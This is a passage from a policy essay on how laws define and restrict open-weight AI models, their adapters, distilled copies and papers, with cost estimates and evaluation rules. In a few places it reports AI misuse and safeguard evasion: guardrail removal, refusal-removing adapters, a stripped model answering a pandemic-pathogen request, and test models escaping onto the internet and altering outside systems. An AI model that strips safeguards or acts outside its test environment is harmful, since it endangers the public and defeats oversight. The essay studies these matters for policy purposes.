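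The final bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, not those other people had downloaded. Nobel and colleagues' claim that open-weight developers could not have met the bill's obligations is therefore too strong for the shutdown requirement. It is more persuasive for the duty of care, because a developer would have had to judge the risk of modifications it had never seen, and a cautious one might have decided not to release its model.

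Other laws, including the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, also use operation counts. A developer can estimate the count before training starts, which is a practical advantage over a test of abilities. But the count doesn't measure what the model learned.

### The framework nobody outside can read

The Trump administration's main instrument in 2026 selects models by their abilities. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, frames AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to design classified tests of how well models can carry out advanced cyber operations. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the agencies also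 set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

Developers of covered models can then join a voluntary framework, in which they give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. Those partners use their early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

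A test of abilities avoids several problems with 4E091. A model is covered if it can break into computer systems well enough, regardless of how many operations went into it or whether the developer trained it from scratch or distilled it from another. But a developer cannot determine alone whether its model is covered, because both the tests and the passing score are secret.

The framework's terms are secret too. The White House says it completed the framework on 1 August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released it. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the public did not know in mid-October which models the framework covers.

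Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the document in August under the Freedom of Information Act. On 1 September it sued four government bodies, including the Commerce Department and the White House cyber office, and asked the court for a preliminary injunction. In its complaint, the group calls the framework a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. It seeks the framework's terms, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the framework. It does not ask the court to strike the framework down, so winning the case would not end the review.

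The little that is publicly known about how the framework treats open models comes from the press and the plaintiffs, whose descriptions conflict. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), published just after a White House meeting with technology companies, reported an exemption for open models. Axios also found that released open models would stay unrestricted. But *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), on Protect Democracy's site, says the framework covers models "that don't release their code to the public".

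An exemption based on code would cover different releases from one based on weights. It could have covered the first LLaMA release, which included the inference code but not the weights. Whether it covered gpt-oss would depend on which code the drafters meant, since OpenAI withheld the training code. Allen may have been using "code" loosely, as many people do, and only the text of the framework could settle the question.

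An exemption for open models also has a timing problem, because the review happens before release, when every model's weights are still private. If the exemption covers only models already released, an American company preparing a powerful open-weight model may still be asked to submit it. If it also covers models that a developer plans to open, it depends on a plan the developer can change. The first reading is better for safety, since the government can still influence a release before it happens and can do very little afterwards.

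### A bill that covers nearly everything

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri took a much broader approach in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would ban the import of AI "technology or intellectual property" developed or produced in China, and the export of AI technology or intellectual property to China. It would also stop Americans from doing AI research in China or with many Chinese organisations.

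Under that wording, it matters little which file someone downloads from a repository. DeepSeek's weights and inference code are AI technology, and its technical report contains technical methods and copyrighted text. A model card is less obviously technology, but its text is also intellectual property. If a download counts as an import, an American who downloaded only the paper to learn how DeepSeek trained its model could be breaking the law.

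Someone who mainly fears a flow of knowledge between the United States and China has good reason to want a rule that also covers papers and code, because a new training method can be more useful to a rival laboratory than last year's weights, and a rule on weights alone would not cover it. But the import ban is hard to defend on that ground, since it would keep Americans from learning Chinese methods while Chinese laboratories could go on learning from each other. It would also hinder security work. Senator Cotton worries about backdoors in Chinese models, and American researchers cannot look for them without obtaining the models, so the ban would need an exception for testing.

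The federal procurement bills that Zhou found before Congress were narrower in a different way. They apply based on who made the product and who is buying it, so they don't need a careful definition of weights. They would bar a government department from using a Chinese model, whether downloaded or accessed through an app, but a private company could go on using it either way.

### Compressed and merged copies

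Definitions of weights become less clear when someone alters the numbers. The simplest alteration is the rounding done in quantization, which might change a weight of 0.4137 to 0.4. Strictly speaking, the model never learned the value 0.4, but the rounded number serves the same function in the model.

The definition in Executive Order 14110 covers the rounded copy, since a rounded weight is still a number inside the model that helps determine its output. The phrase "any value learned during training" covers it less clearly. For foreign models, 4E091 includes a note that such a model remains covered after "fine-tuning, quantization, or other techniques". The main entry has no equivalent note, so a company exporting a rounded American model could have argued that the omission was deliberate. It would probably have lost, because the rounded numbers are still parameters of a model that took 10²⁶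 operations to train.

The public version of Kimi K3 is already low-precision. Its files average roughly four and a half bits per weight, where developers have often used 16, so Moonshot AI must have rounded the weights either during or after training.

Pruning can take a model outside a rule that defines covered models by their number of weights. If someone removes a third of the weights from a model with 12 billion, the remaining 8 billion no longer meet a size test of "tens of billions", even if the model performs almost as well. The number of operations used to train the model would not change.

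A drafter could try to close these gaps by covering any set of numbers that can replace the original weights and produce substantially the same behaviour. The rule would need a test for "substantially", but it would not cover papers or test scores. Covering any value calculated from the weights would be far too wide, because a model calculates everything it writes from its weights, and the test scores in a model card come from what it writes.

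Merging is harder. The simplest method averages the matching weights of two models with the same architecture:

merged weight = (weight in model A + weight in model B) ÷ 2

Averaging weights of 0.2 and 0.6 gives a merged weight of 0.4, which appears in neither original. It is a numerical parameter, so the order's definition covers it. Under SB 1047 the merged model would probably have been a modified copy of both parents. It is less clear whether 4E091 covers the merged model, because averaging involves no training and the entry has no rule for adding up the operations used to train two parents. Suppose both began as the same model, trained with 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and two companies each fine-tuned it with another 0.3 × 10²⁵. Neither version reaches 10²⁶, but the merged model does if the shared training counts once and both rounds of fine-tuning count.

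A literal reader could also have found a loophole. A company that had trained a published model far past the 25 percent limit might average its private version with a small amount of the original, then describe the result as a derivative of published weights made with no additional training. A regulator would surely answer that the earlier training still counts, and adding a sentence that says so would fix the problem. The opposite mistake would be to cover any model that contains any contribution from a restricted one. Hobbyists merge models that are themselves mergers, so one small contribution would bring every later version under the rule, including many whose makers didn't know it was there.

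### Adapters

An adapter leaves the original weights untouched and adds a small correction to them. In the most common kind, the correction to a large table of weights is the product of two much thinner tables:

adjusted weights = original weights + (thin table B × thin table A)

If the original table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. An adapter made of thin tables 10 numbers wide needs only 200,000, or 0.2 percent as many. People can therefore share the adapter as a small file, and users can download the original model separately.

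An adapter does nothing until a user combines it with a model, so whether its numbers are "within an AI model" depends on whether one considers it before or after that step. The wording of 4E091 fits an adapter more easily, because training produced its numbers and they are parameters "for" the larger model. An adapter for a closed model above the threshold therefore probably needed a licence, even though a thief could not use it without the main weights. An adapter for a published model was almost certainly exempt, because training one takes so little computing, even if its only purpose was to remove the model's refusals.

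SB 1047 also has a gap for adapters. Every category in its definition of derivatives starts with a copy of the model, and an adapter file contains no copy. A model combined with an adapter would be a derivative, but the person who publishes the adapter never has to distribute the combined model.

Adding "any learned values that alter the behaviour of a covered model" would close the gap, but it would also cover a hospital that publishes an adapter for medical terms, and some ordinary research. Scientists who study how models work sometimes find a single list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added partway through its calculation. Some of these lists are short enough to print in a paper's appendix, so the rule would cover papers as well as weights. A test based on purpose or effect, such as whether an adapter removes safeguards against weapons work, would cover much less, but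 someone would have to examine each adapter.

### Distilled models

A distilled model has its own weights, numerical parameters that may be fewer than the original's and arranged differently. A ban on releasing the original model's weights would therefore not cover it. SB 1047 would not have treated it as a derivative either, because it is not a copy.

The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to cover distillation with another technical note, which applied when more than ten percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model. The developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations used to train it. The note treated different snapshots and fine-tuned versions of one model as the same source, so a developer could not stay under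 ten percent by rotating among them. If several closed models supplied the data, only the one with the most training counted.

Suppose a company trains a small model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, entirely on private answers from a closed model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The small model's own training uses a twentieth of the threshold, but adding the larger model's training brings the total to more than twice the threshold. The note could therefore have covered a small and fairly weak model because of the model that produced its training data. The exclusion for models no better than the best open one might not have exempted it, because that exclusion is also based on the number of operations.

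The rule also had large exemptions. Training data that was already public did not trigger the count, so a distiller could have looked for public collections of a model's answers. A developer who released the distilled model's weights needed no licence. Moonshot AI's alleged distillation of Fable would therefore have fallen outside 4E091 even if the Bureau had been enforcing it.

Enforcement would also have depended on the developer's records, because a file of weights doesn't list the data the model was trained on. There is a good reason for the ten percent limit and the exemption for published data, though. The public web now contains a great deal of AI-written text, so a rule covering every model trained on another model's outputs would cover practically every new language model, including those whose developers had never deliberately copied anyone.

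### Checkpoints and apps

Developers save snapshots, or checkpoints, as training proceeds. If a model will use 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in all, a checkpoint saved at 0.99 × 10²⁶ is just under the threshold, so 4E091 most naturally excludes it. But training is nine tenths done by then, so the checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the final version, and a buyer with enough chips could finish the training. The definition in Executive Order 14110 does cover this checkpoint, because a partly trained model already contains numbers that determine its output.

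A drafter could extend the threshold to every checkpoint from a run that is expected to pass it. Taken literally, this would include the checkpoint saved before training starts, which contains only random numbers. It would also include early snapshots that researchers use to study how abilities appear during training, and that are much weaker than models anyone can already download. A more sensible rule would cover only checkpoints past a certain share of the planned run, or those that pass a test of abilities. Testing costs more, but it also works when a developer changes the plan.

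It is unclear whether distributing an app that contains weights counts as making them available. When someone installs an app that runs a model on the phone, the weights are installed too. Even if they are encrypted and the licence forbids extracting them, they are still numerical parameters, so sending the app abroad would have meant exporting them under 4E091. The exemption for published weights probably would not have applied, because export law treats weights as published only if there are no restrictions on their further distribution.

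The models in most apps would have fallen below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. By the Bureau's formula, a phone-sized model with 3 billion weights would need more than 5,000 trillion tokens to reach it, far more than anyone uses. However, the distillation note could put a phone-sized model over the threshold if it was distilled from a large closed one. SB 1047 would have covered an app built around a copy of a covered model, because it counted a copy combined with other software as a derivative.

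"Widely available" is a poor fit for apps, because a million people may have the weights on their phones while hardly any of them can get at the file. If the concern is that people will remove a model's safeguards, the test should be whether a skilled person can extract and alter the weights, and encryption only delays that. But without a threshold, a rule that covered every product containing learned weights would be far too broad. It would include cameras that use small neural networks to sharpen pictures and phone keyboards that use them to guess the next word.

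### The recipe without the weights

In the last case, a developer publishes the training code, all the data and the random seed, but not the weights. The seed is a number that fixes the model's random starting values and the order of the training data. In principle, anyone who runs the same program on the same machines gets the same weights.

In practice the match is rarely exact for a large model. Chips working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and because each sum is rounded, the totals can differ slightly. These differences grow over months of training. The resulting model should still be about as capable, which is all most users would want.

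None of the definitions covers this recipe, because the code is instructions, the data is text, and the seed is a number that training didn't produce. The gap is less serious than it first appears, at least at the frontier, because someone with the recipe would still have to pay for the whole training run again, whereas someone with the weights could start work the same day. The Bureau gave this reason for controlling chips and weights together and leaving the rest uncontrolled.

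To close the gap, a law would have to cover information sufficient to reproduce the weights. That would include training code, datasets and papers with enough detail. It might also include public web pages, since they supply much of the data. Such a law would be nearly as broad as Hawley's bill, but not limited to one country.

Adapters are different because they are often easy to recreate. The recipe for one may be a short program and a few thousand example conversations, and someone with a single server can often run it in hours. If a law banned an adapter that removes a model's refusals but left those examples online, people could make a working substitute the same day.

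## Whether a rule on weights can work while papers and code stay public

The simplest law on open-weight models would forbid the release of certain weights and leave the rest of the repository alone. Anyone who thinks such a law would work has to believe three things:

1. People who want to misuse a model need its trained weights, and a description of the model is no substitute.
2. A government can stop a release by acting on the developer and a few large hosts.
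3. Papers and code do not let other people recreate the weights cheaply enough to defeat the law.

The claim about misuse is mostly true, and the claim about recreation is true of very expensive models, at least for some years. The claim about stopping releases is the weakest, because most of the best open-weight models come from companies that American law has little power over.

### Does misuse require the weights?

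*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI. Yoon took a Chinese open-weight model whose guardrails someone had removed and asked it how to make poliovirus in a laboratory, adding that the aim was to start a pandemic. The model answered, though MacCarthy does not report whether the instructions would have worked. The test required a working model, which a technical report does not provide.

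Weights also give a misuser privacy, and MacCarthy notes that removing the guardrails sometimes takes only minutes.

But a rule on weights would do nothing about people who get past a closed model's filters and misuse it through its ordinary website, and closed models are still the most capable. Nor would it do anything about models like the ones that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI, one of the world's richest laboratories, was testing them. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that those models chained together several zero-day exploits, which are attacks on software flaws that the developer doesn't know about or hasn't fixed.

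Documents can also be dangerous without any model. A safety paper might print the exact prompts that defeated a model's filters, and a biology test might include correct answers about growing a virus. A developer can cut those pages and publish the rest, so this is a reason to edit a few documents rather than restrict papers in general.

A rule that covers only weights does not work against rival laboratories, which may learn more from a good paper than from the weights. It therefore makes sense only as a rule against misuse, not as a way to protect a national lead in research.

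### Stopping the developer

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. The answers depend on what the government forbids, which could be publishing a model's weights, storing them for others to download, selling access to the model, or using it.

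A ban on publishing weights is easy to apply to an American company. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that an outside tester's mistake had let Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, reach the internet during a cybersecurity test, and that the model had altered another company's internal systems. MacCarthy reports that Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under a suitable law, the government could have delayed that release by writing to Meta alone, while the only copies were still on its servers.

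Chinese companies are much harder to stop. Hedlin lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable open-weight models, and all four are Chinese. The White House made its distillation charge and the Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions five days before Moonshot AI was due to post Kimi K3's weights, and the company posted them anyway. The threat was about distillation, not publication, so the episode is weak evidence, but it gives little reason to think that Washington could have stopped the release by asking.

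*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that the Chinese government was apparently considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that Chinese companies give weights away to sell the products around them and make foreign customers dependent, much as Huawei did with telecoms equipment. A ban would end that strategy, so the government also has a reason to allow the releases.

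MacCarthy proposes that the United States cooperate with China on a narrow set of dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The two governments already work together against child abuse networks and scam centres. MacCarthy would also require both open and closed models to pass American safety tests before entering the American market, and thinks Washington gives away bargaining power by leaving open models out of its reviews.

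This might work, though market access provides less leverage over a company that gives its product away. It matters to Moonshot mainly because Moonshot also sells access to a hosted version. The two countries would also have to agree on what counts as too dangerous. According to *Beyond the Binary*, which compares the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, developers have no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly.

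### Hosts, mirrors and ordinary users

MacCarthy says people who wanted outlawed weights would have to get them from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these.

A host can easily find exact copies of a banned file by comparing each upload's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, with the banned file's hash. Changing a single number in the file changes the hash, so this check would miss a copy with rounded weights. The host would then have to compare the weights themselves. If thousands of numbers in the same positions nearly match, one model almost certainly came from the other. An uploader can defeat that comparison too by reordering the units inside the network, which moves the weights around without changing the outputs. The host can try to undo the reordering, but this takes extra computation.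 Adapters and merged models are even harder to match.

Weights are also available outside Hugging Face. Alibaba runs a large model-sharing site in China called ModelScope, and people can share files directly through BitTorrent, which is how the first LLaMA weights spread after they leaked. MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng's warning that published weights "are shared globally in minutes". That slightly exaggerates the speed for Kimi K3, whose 1.56 terabytes take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. But a government would still need to act within hours, which is faster than any ban works.

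MacCarthy replies that governments outlaw many things that determined people can still get, including guns and pirated films, and that driving dangerous models underground would keep most people away from them. The strength of this reply depends on the harm. If a model makes it easier to write scam emails, halving the number of scammers who use it should prevent much fraud. But if a model could help someone start a pandemic, one user is enough, and the people most willing to look for a hidden copy are the ones the law most needs to stop.

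Forbidding American companies to sell access to a model would affect far more people than banning downloads, because few customers own a server that can run a model as large as Kimi K3. Most of the people affected would not be dangerous. The AI newsletter Interconnects argued in July 2026 that barring Chinese open-weight models would "demolish the open model economy" developing in the United States, including companies that host or fine-tune models. These businesses rely on new models being better than earlier ones, so letting them keep the old ones would not help for long.

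A ban on use raises difficult questions of scope. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asks how a ban on Chinese models would treat a copy on a company's own server, a version that Americans had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. The copy on a company's server is the hardest to police, since the government would have to inspect the company's computers to find it. The derivative hosted in Europe raises the sovereignty problem. Hugging Face is an American company, and if Washington could order it to remove a model that is legal in France, French users would have good reason to set up a mirror in France, outside the ban's reach.

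Export controls run into similar trouble once weights are public, although Khawam argues that they can still work at the right chokepoints.

### GPT-2, the first natural experiment

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company published a paper, some code and the weights of a small version, but withheld the largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, for fear of misuse, and kept the training data private. These restrictions were close to what a rule on weights alone would require, so the case shows how long such a rule's protection might last.

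In August 2019, about six months after OpenAI withheld the weights of its largest GPT-2 model, two Brown University computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues explain that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being difficult to replicate. They had adapted the code of another public model and collected new web pages to replace OpenAI's dataset. They released their weights partly because others could also replicate the model, and partly because large language models were then the best tools for detecting machine-written text. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI's Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* put the training cost at about $50,000. OpenAI released its own largest version in November.

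The replication was hard even with the paper. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, attempted the same replication that year and in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* complained at length about Google's chips and software, whose documentation he called a "Kafkaesque nightmare". After talking to OpenAI, he decided not to publish the result. So the delay depended partly on how skilled a few people were and whether they thought it right to publish.

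Training a model that matches GPT-2 is now very cheap. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train the original, using 32 of Google's chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. In January 2026 Karpathy trained a slightly better model for about $73, in about three hours on one server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Apidog's *Train Your Own ChatGPT* reports a later record of 1.65 hours and puts the cost at $48, though at Karpathy's hourly price it would be about $40.

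"Better" here means a higher average score on 22 tests. Karpathy's model has different weights from GPT-2 and will differ from it in ways the tests don't measure, but someone who wants to misuse a model needs its abilities, not its exact weights.

Public code made much of this possible. Karpathy's program is free to download and includes many tricks that hobbyists found while competing to train a small model fastest. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, his 2026 account, attributes the 600-fold fall in cost to better hardware, software, algorithms and data.

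GPT-2 was a small project even in 2019, though. Two young researchers could find $50,000 worth of computing, but not $500 million worth.

### DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, tested how far a paper alone can spread a method. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper on how it had taught the model to reason, but not the training code or the data. The method uses problems with answers that a computer can check. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the training code scores each one against the rest:

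advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) ÷ spread of the group's scores

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the spread (the standard deviation) is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The code then adjusts the weights to make the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. After many thousands of problems, the model has learned to reason at length and check its steps.

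Other researchers quickly reproduced parts of this. Within days, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley released TinyZero, a small model trained for less than $30 that had learned to check its own work in a number puzzle. In February a group led by Michael Luo and Sijun Tan released DeepScaleR, which beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on a mathematics competition after about $4,500 of training. Hugging Face started a project called Open-R1 to rebuild the missing data and code in public.

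All of these projects started from somebody else's open weights. TinyZero used a small version of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, and DeepScaleR used a model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Open-R1 trained a Qwen model on answers R1 had generated. None of them had to pay for the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from trillions of words. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning its V3 model into R1 at $294,000, about 5 percent of what it reported for training V3.

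The reproductions of DeepSeek's R1 show that people can use a paper to add a new ability cheaply to a good open-weight model, not that they can recreate a model from a paper alone. A rule that covers only weights is weakest here, because it can't recall models that are already public, and each of them can serve as a base for methods published later.

Even then, DeepSeek's paper left out details needed to reproduce its result. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, in *DAPO* (2025), applied the published method to a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and scored 30 percent on a mathematics competition, where DeepSeek had reported 47 percent with the same starting model. This strong team needed about two months to find several fixes, and reached 50 percent by March. They then published the fixes with their code and data, available for anyone to read.

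The Allen Institute's OLMo models are the best case for rebuilding a model from its documentation, because their training data and code are public, but doing so is still expensive. The institute estimated that its largest Olmo 3 model, released in November 2025 with 32 billion weights, took about 56 days to train on 1,024 H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. Training took roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual formula (6 × weights × tokens, with about six trillion tokens), around an eightieth of the threshold in the repealed export rule. Rebuilding a model above the threshold would therefore cost far more, even with a complete recipe.

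Nobody has much reason to recreate OLMo from its published recipe, because its weights are also free. It remains unclear how closely an outsider with the full recipe would match the original model.

### What it costs to repeat a training run

Efficiency gains make old training runs cheaper to repeat. If a run costs C and the cost of matching it falls g-fold every year, then repeating it t years later costs:

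C ÷ gᵗ

DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training V3 had taken 2.788 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour is $5.576 million. If the cost of repeating that training falls by a factor of three each year (g = 3), it would be $5.576 million ÷ 3², or about $0.62 million, two years later.

The value of 3 is close to a published estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better algorithms alone halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. The estimated halving time ranges from 5 to 14 months, so g could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 5.3.

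Karpathy's newer figures give a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, or 2.7-fold with the later record. Both rates include the effect of cheaper hardware. The table compares g = 2.5 with g = 3 for V3.

| Years after the original run | Cost if g = 2.5 | Cost if g = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.23 million | $1.86 million |
| 2 | $0.89 million | $0.62 million |
| 3 | $0.36 million | $0.21 million |
| 5 | $57,000 | $23,000 |

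The newer value may be too low for large models, because it comes from a very small one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that many improvements help more as models get bigger.

The effect of a rule on weights alone depends partly on where AI progress comes from, because public papers and code would keep spreading better algorithms but have little effect on the price of chips. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* analyses a public contest to train a small model quickly. Between 2024 and 2026, nearly all the improvement came from needing fewer operations, a kind of progress that a ban on weights would not affect. Everything else made training only about 1.1 times faster. The contest started from software that was already highly optimised, so other kinds of improvement may have mattered more in earlier years.

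DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure covers only the final training run. It leaves out salaries, data, earlier research and failed experiments. It also assumes a chip rental price of $2 an hour, although DeepSeek owned its chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put the company's total spending on servers at over $1 billion.

A team working from a good paper could avoid many of the original developers' failures, so the accompanying materials do weaken a rule that covers only weights. But the team would still need engineers who can keep about two thousand chips working together for two months. Few people can do that, and a criminal group probably couldn't hire them.

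### Distillation needs neither the weights nor the paper

A distiller sends many questions to a model and trains another model to predict the answers word by word. The weights can stay on the developer's servers, and the distiller doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model.

Training a model to reason can take very little data. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained an open-weight Qwen model on 1,000 questions with worked solutions written by one of Google's closed models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, and the result beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. As with R1, most of the ability was already in the original model.

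Copying a frontier model more broadly takes many more exchanges. Stout cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot AI, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed, so Anthropic would have had to notice patterns across accounts to detect the copying.

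Stout thinks the companies selling access are best placed to prevent distillation, because they can see payments, proxy connections and patterns of questions long before a regulator could. He also warns that a ban on open models would shield those companies from the consequences of poor security and give them less reason to improve it. The point about detection is persuasive, but the warning is less so, because a company whose model is distilled still loses customers to the copy, wherever the copier is based.

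Distillation matters to a rule on weights alone mostly when a foreign laboratory does it. Even if an American company never released the weights of its best model, a laboratory in Beijing could train a somewhat weaker model on that model's answers and publish the weaker one.

Distillation doesn't justify extending the rule to papers, because the distiller doesn't read them. It does give some reason to keep weights private, since a developer that runs a model only on its own servers can at least watch for distillation and cut it off. Once the weights are public, anyone can use them to produce training data in private and without limit.

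### How much delay, and for whom

All of these routes take time, so a narrow rule can delay access to a model's abilities even where it can't prevent it. Rearranging the cost formula gives the number of years until a repeat fits a given budget:

years = log(C ÷ budget) ÷ log g

Suppose a government keeps the weights of a $500 million model private, everything else about the model is public, and no comparable model is available.

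| Who is trying to repeat it | Budget | Years if g = 2.5 | Years if g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large company | $100 million | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| A well-funded startup | $5 million | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| A pair like the GPT-2 replicators | $50,000 | 10.1 | 8.4 |

These delays would be worth having. A startup or a small extremist group would wait years. A large company or a government would wait a year or two at most, or not at all if it had $500 million to spend.

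Withholding papers and code could lengthen the startup's wait by lowering g. If g fell from 3 to 2, the wait would grow from 4.2 years to 6.6. This is the best argument against limiting the rule to weights, and it underlies proposals to classify AI research. But g would fall that far only if laboratories worldwide stopped publishing, and safety researchers would lose access to the same papers.

The larger problem is the assumption that no comparable model is available. In practice, people wait only until somebody publishes a model about as good, and that has been taking months. According to Hedlin, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Hedlin also notes that the overall gap is narrowing. A ban on American releases would not lengthen the wait much, because most of the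 models that end it are Chinese. It would matter only when an American company was about to publish something better than any Chinese model. The United States would get the delays in the table only if China adopted the same rule and both countries kept weights from leaking.

The value of a few months depends on what defenders do with them. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that if closed models are safe and open ones are dangerous, a lead of about six months gives people time to prepare, using warnings and help from the closed models. That is plausible for software, where a company can often fix a flaw within weeks of learning about it. It is much less reassuring for biology, where Amodei warns in Anthropic's July statement that defence could take years.

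## Evaluations and model cards that regulators demand

To stop the release of dangerous weights, a government has to know which weights are dangerous. Nobody can tell by looking at the file, so someone has to test the model and write down the results. Even a rule that restricts only weights may therefore need evaluations and model cards, and the regulator will usually want more of them.

### Deciding which models a rule covers

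A compute threshold, like the 10²⁶ operations in the repealed export rule, calls for training records. Anyone can count the weights in a published file, but the file doesn't show how many words the developer trained them on, so outsiders can only guess at the total for a model like Kimi K3. A regulator with access to the developer's chip logs could use a different sum:

operations = chips × seconds × top speed of each chip × share of top speed achieved

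OpenAI reports that training its larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million H100-hours. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so if OpenAI trained in 16-bit, the training used at most about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That would put the model below any compute threshold of 10²⁵ or more, which regulators could establish without evaluating its capabilities.

A capability threshold calls for a test, and test scores are noisy. Suppose a rule covers any model that solves at least half of a set of hacking tasks, and a model solves 46 out of 100. The standard error of a score p on n tasks is:

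√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.05

The true rate could plausibly be up to two standard errors higher or lower, between 36 and 56 percent, so the test hasn't shown whether the model is above or below the threshold. The same score on 1,000 tasks would narrow the range to between 43 and 49 percent, but writing that many good hacking tasks is expensive.

The number of attempts can matter more. If a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a task on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is:

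1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

The success rate is 5 percent for one try and 92 percent for fifty. A company that hosts a model can cut off a customer who keeps trying, but nobody can cut off a person running downloaded weights. A test for an open-weight model should therefore allow many tries, and the model card should state how many it allowed.

A required evaluation should also cover altered versions of the model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call for "model tampering evaluations", in which testers fine-tune or otherwise modify a model before measuring what it can do. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, so a test of the unmodified model may mostly measure refusals that users can remove. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible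 in biology and hacking, and reported that even these versions stayed below its "High" risk level.

Model cards often leave out details that a regulator would need. Casper and colleagues compare attempts to filter dangerous material out of training data, one of the few safeguards that a user can't just switch off. In some experiments filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks, but one test on gpt-oss found its filtering ineffective. The difference is hard to explain, partly because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed.

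Compute is the easier thing to check, then, and capability is the thing a government cares about. The European Union uses both.

### Article 53 and its open-source exemption

Article 53 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025. It gives developers of general-purpose models four duties:

- write technical documentation, including how they tested the model and what they found, and hand it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request
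- give documentation to companies that build the model into their own products
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

Developers of open models can be exempt from only the two documentation duties. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence fails this test if it forbids commercial use or restricts companies with many users, so Meta's usual Llama licence would not qualify.

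This arrangement is odd from a safety regulator's point of view. A qualifying developer must publicly describe its training data, mainly for the benefit of copyright holders, but Article 53 does not require it to record any test results. The exemption makes sense if outsiders will test the published weights themselves, which they probably will for a famous model but perhaps not for an obscure one.

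The exemption does not apply if a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. To contest the classification, it must present evidence that its model is, exceptionally, not capable enough to pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

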